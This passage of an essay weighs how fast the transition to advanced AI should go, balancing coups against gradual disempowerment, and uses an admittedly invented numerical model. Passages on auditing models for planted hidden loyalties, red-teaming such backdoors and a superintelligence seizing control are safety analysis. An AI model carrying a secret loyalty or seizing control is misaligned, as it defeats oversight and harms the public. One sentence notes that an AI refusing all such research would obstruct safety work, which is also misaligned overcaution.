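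Some of Amodei's proposals would be expensive for Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they negligently cause even if they comply with the new rules, and that states should be free to pass stricter ones. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for this.

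Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. That is a substantial delay in an industry where the top model has recently kept its place for a median of about seven weeks. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion by selling shares, so it could afford to wait more easily than most of its rivals. A safety measure may therefore entrench the company that proposes it, even if the proposal is sincere.

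### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money. They rely mostly on the public statements of 12 September. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) adds that they cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies said that competition was too strong for any one company to slow down alone. Executives can publicly support the same idea without having made a deal, so the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies actually agreed.

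ETV Bharat reports that the plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself for safety reasons, and that they don't mind companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to a private agreement, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes them as calling a "shortcut". The two kinds of slowdown they accept, by one company alone or by a government for everyone, are the two that Carlsmith thinks concentrate little power. Voters can replace a government that regulates badly, but they have no such power over four companies with a private agreement.

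Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start providing assurance about safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse".

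The legal uncertainty is older than this dispute. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) described real concern within AI companies that cooperating on safety might attract antitrust regulators. A writer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, considers a coordinated pause the hardest case, and notes that one leading company expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. If the law forbids companies from promising this to one another, each may keep going because the others do. An article in Lawfare suggests that US agencies could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research against the harm to competition, instead of treating cooperation as automatically illegal. That would help with shared research, but a joint decision to release worse products is much closer to what antitrust law exists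 to prevent.

Legislation would settle much of this, but Ya Libnan reports that none had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI weighed heavily for more than half of voters in an exit poll, but that it was still unclear what Congress would do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams. A ban would stop the leading companies as well as those behind them, though the leading companies would still have the best permitted models.

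### The same objection between countries

Chinese state media criticized the United States much as Cohere had criticized its larger rivals. Tom's Hardware quotes China Daily, which compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, which saw it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

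Amodei does want the United States to stay ahead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he asked for a ban on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and an end to remote access from China to data centres. He argued that a secure lead would give American companies room to be careful. This is a milder version of restraint by a dominant power, in which one side slows down voluntarily while limiting how fast the other can go. According to NPR, Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has instead called for a negotiated freeze with China.

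The United States might keep its lead even if it alone slowed down. ChinaTalk estimates that limits on compute or on automated research would use up some of the American lead, but probably not all of it. If companies kept developing new models but delayed releasing them, the lead might last or even grow, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

Delayed release would also leave the companies with better AI than the public can use, and such exclusive access makes coups easier. Exclusive access may already be increasing, since Ya Libnan reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Requiring a company to wait before using its own new model for research avoids this problem, because it restricts the company too.

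### How a few people could end up in charge without a coup

Power can become concentrated without anyone enforcing a slowdown. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, described how a country like the United States could keep its elections while a small group made the important decisions. In her scenario, political parties use AI to help choose their candidates, and the technology companies that supply it bias it towards candidates who approve of what the companies are doing. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete by promising larger payments from the state, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few owners and executives decide foreign policy, what to invest in and what information people see.

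Hadshar expects AI to make it easier to turn wealth into power. Someone with $1 billion could pay 10,000 people $100,000 each for a year, but he would have to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the work and organise them. Some would refuse if he wanted something abhorrent. If AI could do any job, he could instead buy computing power and run more copies of it. The power he gained could make him richer, which would let him buy more AI. Cheap AI would also help poorer people, but Hadshar expects the rich to have far more computing power and better systems.

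People would normally try to stop a small group from becoming so powerful, but Hadshar's main worry here is that they may no longer understand what is happening. The world might change too fast for them to follow, or powerful people might deliberately spread confusion and make it harder for others to find things out. She thinks the danger is greatest when unequal wealth, confusion and deliberate power grabs reinforce one another. For example, a rich company could use its AI to turn the public against its opponents, and then face less resistance when it took control of a government department.

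The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that much of this is familiar. Large companies already influence politics, and the Industrial Revolution made factory owners rich without ending in rule by a handful of them. Hadshar agreed that she was predicting something far more extreme than anything in the past, because factory owners still needed workers, who could refuse to work, whereas AI might eventually do everything of economic value. If AI stopped at its present level, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power. Her more extreme prediction therefore depends on AI replacing most human work, which hasn't happened.

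In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain why the people at the top might neglect everyone else. They compare AI to oil, as Kulveit and colleagues do, and expect governments and companies that get their income from AI to have little reason to invest in people. They also expect companies to replace junior employees first and the people who run the company last. The recent fall in employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI fits this pattern, though remote work may also explain it.

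### Does a slower pace make this drift worse?

Hadshar's scenario is gradual in the sense that it grows out of present-day politics, but it isn't necessarily slow. AI progress keeps accelerating, and people can't respond partly because too much is changing at once. A slower pace would reduce that part of the problem by giving journalists more time to investigate and voters more time to understand the findings.

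The effect on wealth is less clear. Suppose the owners of AI companies hold 10 percent of a country's wealth, and their wealth grows by 10 percent a year while the country's total grows by 5 percent. They will hold about 16 percent after ten years and 40 percent after thirty. A longer transition gives their share more years to grow, although a shorter one could concentrate wealth just as much if it made all wealth grow faster. A longer transition also gives voters more elections in which they can choose to tax the owners.

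The timing of a slowdown also matters. If governments held AI at a level where companies still needed most workers, people would keep the bargaining power that limits Hadshar's scenario. If governments paused only after AI could do nearly all work, the pause would do little to stop the owners of existing systems from getting richer. Such a pause could prevent superintelligence and still leave most people without influence.

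### When most people lose influence, who gains it?

Hadshar's scenario has both gradual disempowerment and power concentration, although the supposed trade-off treats them as opposite dangers. If 10,000 owners and executives came to make all the important decisions in a country of 100 million adults, without a coordinated seizure of power, almost everyone would have lost their influence, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. If nobody could remove those 10,000 people, power would also be concentrated, and humans would still rule the country.

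Competition could later push even the owners to leave their decisions to AI, because those who held back would lose ground to rivals, as cautious firms do. But a group with no serious rivals can go slowly and keep control for itself. A slow transition could therefore take influence from most people while a few owners keep theirs, and then from the owners too, unless they become powerful enough to stop competing.

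Choosing a slow pace to avoid concentrated power is risky. A slow transition makes it harder to turn a short lead into sudden control, but a few people could still gain control gradually. And if the slow pace depends on a single body that can restrain everyone else, whoever controls that body could use it to rule.

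## Is there a pace that keeps both risks low?

If a longer transition makes a seizure of power less likely but gives people more years in which to lose influence, the safest length is somewhere between very short and very long. A simple model can illustrate how that length depends on the assumptions. The model comes from no published source and its numbers are invented, so it can't show how long the transition should take.

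### A model with invented numbers

Suppose the transition lasts T years and the chance of a seizure of power is 0.4·e^(−T/5). That is 40 percent if everything happens at once, and it halves about every three and a half years. Suppose also that gradual disempowerment has a constant yearly hazard h. If h is 1 percent, people who still have influence in January have about a 1 percent chance of losing it for good by December. If the two risks are independent:

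Chance of avoiding both = (1 − 0.4·e^(−T/5)) × e^(−hT)

Making the transition slightly longer raises the first factor and lowers the second. At the best length, the two proportional changes cancel out:

0.08·e^(−T/5) / (1 − 0.4·e^(−T/5)) = h

Solving this for T gives:

Best T = 5 × ln(0.08/h + 0.4)

The transition length with the lowest total risk is about 14 years if h is 0.5 percent, 10.6 years if it is 1 percent and 7.4 years if it is 2 percent. If h is 1 percent, the total risk is about 33 percent for a one-year transition, 24 percent for a three-year one and 14 percent for a 10.6-year one.

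Near the best length, a few years more or less make little difference to the total risk. A planner who aimed for 10.6 years when h was really 2 percent would face a total risk of 23.0 percent instead of 21.6. If h was really 0.5 percent, the risk would be 9.7 percent instead of 9.0. Overshooting also adds less risk than undershooting by the same number of years. At h = 1 percent, a five-year transition and a twenty-year one both have a total risk of about 19 percent, although the first is less than six years too short and the second is more than nine years too long.

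If the hazard h is above about 13 percent, the best length is zero, because even the first extra year does more harm than good. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz suggests that people might lose influence within only a few years. If that happened because AI was improving quickly, slower progress would delay the loss too, and the hazard would not be the same every year, so his suggestion may not support an h that high.

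The risks may not be independent either. A co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues wrote in a LessWrong reply that gradual disempowerment probably makes a takeover more likely, much as races between developers do, and that the paper had not worked out this connection. The reply was about takeovers in general, but a coup would also be easier in a country whose citizens had already lost most of their influence. The chance of a seizure of power might then stop falling after some years, or start to rise, and the best length would be shorter.

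### Changing one assumption at a time

In the model, every extra year adds to the risk of disempowerment. If that risk instead depends only on how far automation goes, a transition that takes twice as long has half the yearly hazard, and the total chance of disempowerment is the same at any pace. Slower is then always better, because it lowers the risk of a seizure of power.

Slower is also always better if institutions learn fast enough. Suppose the hazard starts at 2 percent a year and then falls as 0.02·e^(−t/3), where t is the number of years since the transition began. It halves about every two years, and the chance of disempowerment never exceeds 6 percent however long the transition lasts. The table compares the total risk under the three assumptions:

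| Length of transition | Constant hazard of 1% a year | Fixed 10% chance at any pace | Hazard that falls as institutions learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33% | 39% | 34% |
| 3 years | 24% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 years | 19% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 years | 14% | 15% | 11% |
| 20 years | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 30 years | 26% | 10% | 6% |

In all three columns, a longer transition is safer up to about ten years. What happens after that depends on the column. In this model, someone who expected a two-year transition would want to slow it down under any of the three assumptions.

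The last column is right only if institutions learn quickly. If the hazard also started at 2 percent but took about seven years to halve, there would again be a best length, about 14 years. Whether slower is always better depends on whether the danger of disempowerment falls faster than the danger of a seizure.

In the model so far, any pace can be chosen freely. But a 10.6-year transition may need a central enforcer. If that enforcer adds an independent 15 percent risk of a seizure of power, the total risk rises from 14 to about 27 percent. This is higher than the 24 percent risk of an unenforced three-year transition, but lower than the 33 percent risk of an unenforced one-year transition. The enforced 10.6-year transition would be safer than the unenforced three-year one only if the enforcer added a seizure risk of less than about 11.5 percent.

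An enforcer might also become more dangerous the longer it lasts. If it added a risk of 1 percent for every year of the transition instead of 15 percent at once, this would have the same effect as doubling h from 1 to 2 percent, and the best length would fall to 7.4 years. People who agree that the world should slow down could therefore still disagree about how much, depending on their trust in the enforcer.

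### Who thinks a slower pace would help

People disagree about pace partly because they disagree about whether each of the two risks rises or falls as the transition gets longer. On the trade-off view, a slower pace lowers the risk of a seizure of power and raises the risk of disempowerment. *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to this view. Its author had long expected a fast takeoff and therefore a unipolar world, but became at least half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow, and then worried much more about competition in which everybody cuts corners because everybody else does. The post discusses what to work on in a slow world and doesn't address whether a fast one would be preferable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also link a slow takeoff to having many actors, but don't decide whether that is good.

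The AI Futures Project, which wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, thinks a slower pace would reduce the concentration of power as well as the risk of losing control to AI. *A short summary of AI 2040*, an unofficial guide to the group's scenario, quotes the group as saying that the plan should appeal to anyone worried about concentrated power, except the people who would otherwise end up with it. In the summary writer's own view, excessive speed would also worsen gradual disempowerment. Speed could worsen both risks if people can no longer follow events, a danger that 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also raises.

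According to Axios, however, the plan would also make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. If the plan worked, the spread of power might be a bigger reason than the delay.

Even this plan would be fast by ordinary standards. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, describes economic growth roughly doubling every year and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. People would lose most of their bargaining power as workers about five years before superintelligence arrived. The plan might well prevent a coup, but people would need some other source of influence during those five years to prevent gradual disempowerment.

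It is hard to find anyone who argues that a faster transition would reduce both risks. The closest candidate is Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström attacks it as accelerationist, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances in *Full speed ahead*. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, if it exempted national security, AI work would move to the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater danger of coups. Enforcing a pause could also require a strong control apparatus that pushed the world towards totalitarianism. Someone who thought these effects were large, and that people lose influence with every passing year, would favour a faster transition as a way to reduce both risks.

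Bostrom's case for speed is that superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, which kill most of the 170,000 people who die every day. He weighs those deaths against the chance that AI kills everyone, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

Others care less about the pace than about who holds the technology. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of private companies are coming to decide who may work on the most advanced AI, and that people accept this in the name of safety. He wants a research commons, a shared pool of resources large enough for outside researchers to compete with the companies, though not openness at all costs. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, treats speed and centralisation as separate variables and gives every scenario two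 endings, so neither variable determines the outcome. It holds that open-weight models prevent power from concentrating but require strong defences against misuse.

Some people would favour rapid open diffusion, in which developers release capable models quickly to everyone, because it might slow down the most dangerous part of the transition. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes AI capability as the combined result of how much developers spend, how much computing a dollar buys, and how well software uses that computing. In the model, AI begins to improve explosively once it reaches a fixed level of capability. AI researchers will find more quick improvements left to make if developers reach that level with poor software and enormous spending than if they reach it with good software. Open-source developers can't afford the largest computers, so they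 work on better software, and the post concludes that a strong open-source community might make the explosive phase slower.

The AI Futures Project also wants to spread knowledge, but it favors publishing the algorithms and not the weights of the most advanced models, which are the files anyone would need to run them. A secret project could use the weights to start its own intelligence explosion. In the group's default forecast, AI goes from outperforming top human experts to superintelligence in only two months. Terrorists could also remove the model's safeguards and use it to design biological weapons.

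At any pace, diffusion may make it harder for one actor to seize control but also add to the competition that erodes human influence.

### Moving quickly at first and slowly later

The pace can vary during the transition. Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move fairly quickly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines loosely, and then be ready to pause before deploying it widely.

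His basic model resembles the one above, because waiting reduces a risk taken all at once but adds to another that accumulates. The best delay before launching AGI is:

Best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that an immediate launch would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. A person's yearly risk of dying is m₀ before AGI and m₁ after a successful launch. Bostrom sets these at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400. If p is 50 percent and safety research removes a fifth of the remaining danger each year, the formula gives a best delay of about seven years. If research removes nine-tenths each year, the best delay is less than two years. If it removes only a hundredth, waiting achieves so little that the best delay is zero.

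Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once they have the real system, he expects weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, about another year of fast progress, and then a slowdown as the easier problems run out. In his calculations, the best choice is therefore often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. In some cases it is also better to build the system sooner, so that researchers can benefit from the rapid progress without making everyone wait longer overall.

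Concentrating the delay in the right period also lowers the risk considerably in the invented model. Suppose that only time spent in the second half of the transition helps to prevent a seizure of power, because courts and armies can't prepare properly until they have seen what capable AI does. At h = 1 percent and a uniform pace, the best length for the transition is 14.8 years, with a total risk of about 22 percent. If people could get through the first half almost instantly and spend 10.6 years on the second, the total risk would be about 14 percent.

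For the two risks considered here, though, the best time to pause may be earlier than Bostrom suggests. If a company has AGI but waits two years to deploy it, safety researchers can study the finished system, which is why Bostrom favors pausing then. But the company's executives would have exclusive access to the system during those two years, which could be politically dangerous unless outsiders were given access too.

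A pause just before AI can replace most human work would also preserve people's bargaining power. Suppose the yearly chance of disempowerment is 0.2 percent while employers still need most people and 2 percent afterwards. Over eleven years, the total chance is about 4 percent if ten of those years come before that point, and about 18 percent if only one does.

A pause before AI can replace most workers gives researchers only weaker systems to study, and some of what they learn may not apply to stronger ones. Governments could pause both before and after AI reaches that point, but they would have to enforce both pauses. With a lead of only a few months, the leading company could hardly carry out either pause alone.

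Moving quickly at first can also make it harder to slow down later. In the model that favours open-source software, the author tested a case where developers used up the room for higher spending three times as fast before the explosive phase. The top speed of that phase rose from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude of effective computing a year, mainly because a larger training computer can run more AI researchers once training ends. The author calls these figures illustrative and warns that the post may be wrong in important ways. One reader objected that it treated the room for higher spending as fixed, when it grows as the world produces more chips. But the direction of the effect matters for Bostrom's advice, because developers who move quickly at first by buying ever larger computers might be going faster when they need to slow down.

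A complete halt followed by a race could be worse than either alone. The AI Futures Project proposes a temporary pause followed by slow, supervised progress. It considered a longer halt but thought even a well-run one would plausibly collapse into another dangerous race within about a decade. Suppose that in the invented model, governments halt AI development for ten years when AI already does much of the work, and the agreement then collapses into a one-year race. The seizure risk is the same as in a one-year transition, but the disempowerment risk accumulates over all eleven years. With h at 1 percent, the two risks add up to about 40 percent, which is worse than a one-year race with no halt. The project grants that a full halt would be better if the agreement were stable and building stronger AI early did little for safety.

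A government need not set a launch date in advance. In another of Bostrom's models, researchers repeatedly test the system as they make it safer. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This does better than any fixed delay if the people in charge act on the results. No comparable test exists for whether a country's courts could stop a coup, or whether its citizens would keep their influence without jobs. Governments that wanted to adjust the pace to these dangers would first have to decide what to measure.

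### What if one outcome is worse than the other?

The model counts a seizure of power and gradual disempowerment as equally bad. Suppose instead that a seizure is w times as bad, and that people choose the pace with the lowest expected harm:

Expected harm = w × 0.4·e^(−T/5) + (1 − e^(−hT))

At h = 1 percent, the best length is ln(8w)/0.19 years. This gives 10.9 years when w is 1, slightly more than before because the formula includes both harms if both happen. The best length is 14.6 years if a seizure is twice as bad and 7.3 years if it is half as bad. Each doubling of its relative severity adds about 3.6 years.

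A seizure could be worse because it might be very hard to undo. According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, AI could produce states more stable and more totalitarian than any before. A ruler who no longer needed human helpers might also keep his regime going longer than earlier dictators did, by using AI to extend his life or secure his chosen successor.

Gradual disempowerment might be just as permanent, and there would be nobody in charge who could decide to reverse it. A dictator is at least human and may want people to live well. But the harm from gradual disempowerment could range from people living comfortably with little say to people lacking the means to survive. So neither outcome is always worse, and w depends on which versions people expect.

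How long each outcome lasts could matter more than how bad it is at first. Suppose people have a 5 percent chance each year of recovering from gradual disempowerment but only a 0.5 percent chance of removing an AI-backed dictator. Disempowerment would then last 20 years on average and the dictatorship 200. If life were equally bad under both, the dictatorship would do ten times as much harm. In the formula, that would lengthen the best transition to about 23 years. If dictatorship were easier to escape than disempowerment, the same reasoning would favor a shorter transition.

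*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all, provided the AI is aligned. It argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that not handing control to something better could be a grave mistake. If that is right, some of what the model counts as disempowerment would be an improvement. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration. If that ratio held for a five-year transition in the original model, h would be about 0.3 percent and the best length would be 16 or 17 years. Both opinions favour a slower transition than in the example with h at 1 percent, as long as the delay does not itself concentrate power.

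Irreversibility is also a reason to keep the pace adjustable, since a country that is moving too slowly can usually speed up, but nobody can undo a superintelligence's seizure of control. However, Bostrom points out that a pause can become a permanent ban if people who are comfortable now keep postponing the launch. He thinks competition would normally prevent this, and worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion over timing. Such an actor or body is also the most likely to be able to enforce a slow pace.

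Somebody has to choose these weights, and people's interests differ. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason to accept risk for an early cure than the young and healthy do. On LessWrong, one reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected to leaving the decision to an imaginary social planner. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery, and the reader replied that the patient has no say in his analysis about whether or when to operate. A government that picked a pace by calculating expected harm could make the same mistake, and it would already be taking away some of its citizens' influence if it didn't ask them how much they valued having a say.

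## Which measures reduce one risk without raising the other?

The obvious remedy for each risk tends to worsen the other. A body strong enough to restrain every firm and government could stop the competition that pushes them to replace people with AI, but anyone who wanted to rule would then need to capture only that body. Giving strong AI to as many people as possible protects against a would-be ruler, because his opponents have it too. But it creates more competitors, each with a reason to hand decisions to AI before the others do.

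Reducing one risk need not raise the other, because the two have different causes. Someone trying to seize power needs AI that their opponents lack, or AI that obeys only them. People gradually lose influence because organisations that rely on AI outgrow those that rely on people. Giving strong AI to a court or an opposition party can therefore make power harder to seize without making it easier for a retailer to dismiss its staff.

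### Who gets to use the strongest AI

Forethought recommends that no single person or small group should have sole use of a dangerous capability. How widely developers should share AI depends on what it can do. Where possible, they should give the public access to AI that offers strategic advice or does general office work. They should give AI that does AI research to many employees and to outside auditors, who need it to find hidden loyalties in AI systems. The public should not have access to AI that can design weapons, and several government bodies should oversee its use. If a developer withholds a capability from the public, trusted outsiders should get the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Forethought's suggestions for this group include the company's board, regulators, legislators from several parties and officials of friendly governments.

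Giving courts and parliaments AI as good as the executive's deals directly with exclusive access. If a president asks his AI how to weaken the courts, the judges can ask theirs what he might try and how to stop him. It also adds few competitors, since these institutions don't compete for market share. Public release would give citizens better political advice, but it would also give every firm a cheap substitute for its managers. Forethought thinks sharing this kind of AI widely is unlikely to be catastrophic, but it is considering misuse, not the effect on jobs.

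Institutions can share access to AI at any pace of transition if they prepare early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that current rules make it hard for American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters to use the best publicly available models, and suggests revising those rules now.

The main weakness is that access to a model is of little use without the chips to run it. An opposition party with the president's model but a thousandth of his computing power can run only a thousandth as many copies. And if the president's allies control the legislature and the courts, those branches may have the AI but not use it against him.

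### Rules and audits against serving one person

Forethought also wants developers to train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups or hidden loyalties. Developers would put these rules in the model specification, a document that describes how they intend the AI to behave.

Good rules for AI behaviour are hard to write. Safety researchers sometimes give a model a hidden aim and test whether auditors can find it, so an AI that refused all such work would hold up safety research. Forethought suggests that the AI could help but keep a log, which reviewers would later compare with the researcher's official duties. When the AI's specification is unclear, an AI that followed its writers' intentions would give those writers too much power, because they could have intentions that nobody else knew about.

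Auditors also have to check that the AI follows the rules, and Forethought thinks they need the model, its training data, the code and the code's change history to do this. A developer can store a digital fingerprint of the finished model in several places, which would reveal any later tampering. It can also put different teams in charge of different stages of development, so that an executive would need several accomplices to plant a secret loyalty. A team of testers can try to plant one under realistic conditions.

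Forethought proposes that nobody should control enough AI weapons to stage a coup. Control might have to be split more than ten ways, because Davidson thinks a tenth of a robot army might be enough if the rest did nothing. Orders to large groups of robots could instead require the approval of several people. Armies should also buy from several suppliers, and those suppliers should not all rely on the same company's AI, or that company could corrupt every weapon.

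These rules do little about gradual disempowerment, since a law-abiding AI can still replace an accountant. But one of Forethought's more tentative ideas could reduce both risks. Governments could forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on people at home, leaving human soldiers to deal with any revolt. A ruler would then still need those soldiers to obey him, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence gives governments a reason to treat people well. A country with slow human officers might lose a battle against a foreign army, but keeping humans in charge of domestic order would give its rivals no similar advantage. The rule would fail if the ruler could declare his opponents foreign invaders.

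A powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that some are hard for one person to remove. For example, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Also, many people might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The rules could work at any pace, but researchers first have to find reliable ways to detect hidden loyalties, and a fast transition gives them less time.

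### Letting outsiders see what companies have

Transparency makes it harder to prepare a seizure of power in secret. Forethought wants companies to report what their strongest models can do, who uses them and with how much computing power. This would include models that companies use only internally. Legislators from all major parties, expert bodies and many employees would see the full reports, and the public would see a version without dangerous details. The law would protect whistleblowers, and AI systems would alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

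Transparency could also help people notice that they are losing influence, but the most useful information would come from the organisations that use AI. Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how much widely read material people still write and how much of national output AI produces. They also suggest tracking how complicated new laws are, as a rough sign of whether humans can still understand them.

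Companies can report what a model does without revealing how they built it, so transparency doesn't have to help competitors much. Its main weakness is that knowing about a danger doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. Reports are also more useful when AI progress is slow. If capability doubles every month, a quarterly report is badly out of date before anyone can act on it.

### Limits on AI and stronger democracy

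Besides measurement, Kulveit and colleagues propose three kinds of response to gradual disempowerment. One is to limit AI's influence. Laws could restrict AI systems' ownership of assets and require humans to oversee critical decisions. Governments could also tax AI revenue to support human work in important sectors.

Such limits may also make a coup harder, because officials who must approve decisions can refuse. But Kulveit and colleagues expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps, since firms would gain by evading them. Suppose human oversight costs a bank $50 million a year and regulators catch one offender in five. The fine must be more than $250 million to make cheating unprofitable. If AI improves until oversight costs the bank $500 million, the fine must be more than $2.5 billion. Countries that keep the limits may also fall behind those that don't. Preventing this would take an international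 agreement, and someone could use the body that enforced it worldwide to gain power.

Governments could also strengthen human influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI whose work people can understand, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. Delegates are promising because they could negotiate at the speed of other AI systems, and people lose to AI partly by being slow. But someone who approves everything a delegate does without understanding it has little control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, because AI could already have changed the culture that shapes how people vote.

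The remaining proposal is research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for achieving this. Governments can't adopt a solution before researchers have found one, so their proposals depend more on a slow pace than Forethought's measures against coups do.

### Broad ownership of AI income and computing power

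A tax on AI can fund payments that replace lost wages, but the recipients then depend on the state. Shares in AI companies might leave them more independent, though that would vary with who controls the shares.

Suppose a national fund owns 20 percent of every AI company on behalf of 100 million adults. If a minister appoints the fund's managers, he gains great influence over the whole industry, which could help him seize power. Letting citizens vote their own shares would deny him that influence, but each citizen would have a tiny vote and little reason to study the companies, so most might leave the choice to a professional manager or an AI adviser. If citizens can sell their shares, those who need money may sell to the rich. The government could ban such sales, but citizens would then rely on it to keep the ban.

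Citizens could instead own a right to some computing power, which would partly solve the problem of having a model but no chips. People who preferred money could rent theirs to the highest bidder, but could stop if a government became dangerous. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and important parts of the chip supply chain across democracies, so that no single government controls them all.

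Broad ownership can reduce both risks if citizens control what they own. Owners would still face pressure to let AI make decisions, because even a company with 100 million shareholders has to compete. Workers would also have to win broad ownership while employers and governments still needed them.

### AI tools for citizens and legislatures

A small group can gain power more easily when nobody else understands what is happening. Forethought suggests building AI tools that check claims, forecast the effects of policies and keep politicians informed. It cites an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

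Such tools could help legislators notice a gradual power grab and help voters see that they were losing influence. They add little to the competition that drives disempowerment, since helping a citizen understand a bill doesn't replace anybody's labour. But an AI persuasive enough to correct people's false beliefs may also be able to create them. If every legislator used the same AI adviser, whoever secretly controlled it could mislead them all. It would help to use several suppliers and tools that show their evidence.

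People might also come to depend on the tools and lose the ability to judge for themselves, as Sahoo fears. Legislators could limit this by working through some questions without AI. They would have more time to do so in a slow transition, although AI advice is most valuable when events move quickly.

### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in 2023 that people accelerate technologies that favour defence over attack. He calls this "d/acc", where the d can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy. Examples include secure software, better air filters and faster vaccine development.

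Defensive technology makes it safer to spread AI widely, and it doesn't require a slow transition. If hospitals have secure computers and cities can contain an epidemic, governments have less reason to restrict strong AI to a few trusted groups. Secure military software would also protect a robot army against a plotter who tried to hack it.

But better defence does almost nothing to stop firms from replacing people. If it leads governments to let AI spread faster, it may even add to the competition. Some defensive tools also help attackers. Forethought points out that a defender has to find a flaw in software before fixing it, and an attacker can use the same discovery. Forethought therefore wants several people to monitor even defensive uses of AI that finds such flaws.

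### Keeping AI short of autonomous general systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop companies from combining high autonomy, wide generality and superior intelligence in one system. Companies could still build what he calls "Tool AI", which has one of these properties or, with more care, two. For example, a self-driving car acts independently but has a narrow task, and a very capable AI adviser answers questions on many subjects but takes no action.

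Governments would forbid any model from using more than 10²⁷ calculations in total or more than 10²⁰ per second. A system running at the speed limit would reach the total in about 116 days. AI chips could help enforce these limits by blocking connections to unapproved chips or by shutting down when their licence expired. Companies that built autonomous, general and highly capable systems would be liable for any harm, even if they were careful, and their executives could face criminal charges. Companies could avoid the strictest liability by showing that their system lacked one of the three properties or that people could reliably control it. Later, developers would need a licence from a regulator before building the most capable systems.

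If this worked, it would probably reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment more than any other measure here, because companies would still need people to act and make decisions. It would also deny a would-be ruler a superintelligent strategist. But even a tool that only gives advice can erode human control. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI gives such good advice that he is eventually reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead".

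The limits would slow the transition, but they would be hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that a general and highly capable system may be easy to make autonomous, and that better algorithms might force governments to lower the caps. Autonomous systems have also spread since he wrote in March 2025, so governments would now have to take products away from customers, which is usually harder than stopping companies from developing them.

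Chips that stop working without a licence would also give whoever issues the licences power over everyone else's AI. By default, the issuer would be the company that sells the chips. Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from several independent parties. Buterin made a similar proposal in 2025, in which large AI computers would need weekly approval from three international bodies. Each approval would apply to all the computers at once, so nobody could switch off an opponent's machines and leave their own running.

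### How to restrain the body that restrains AI
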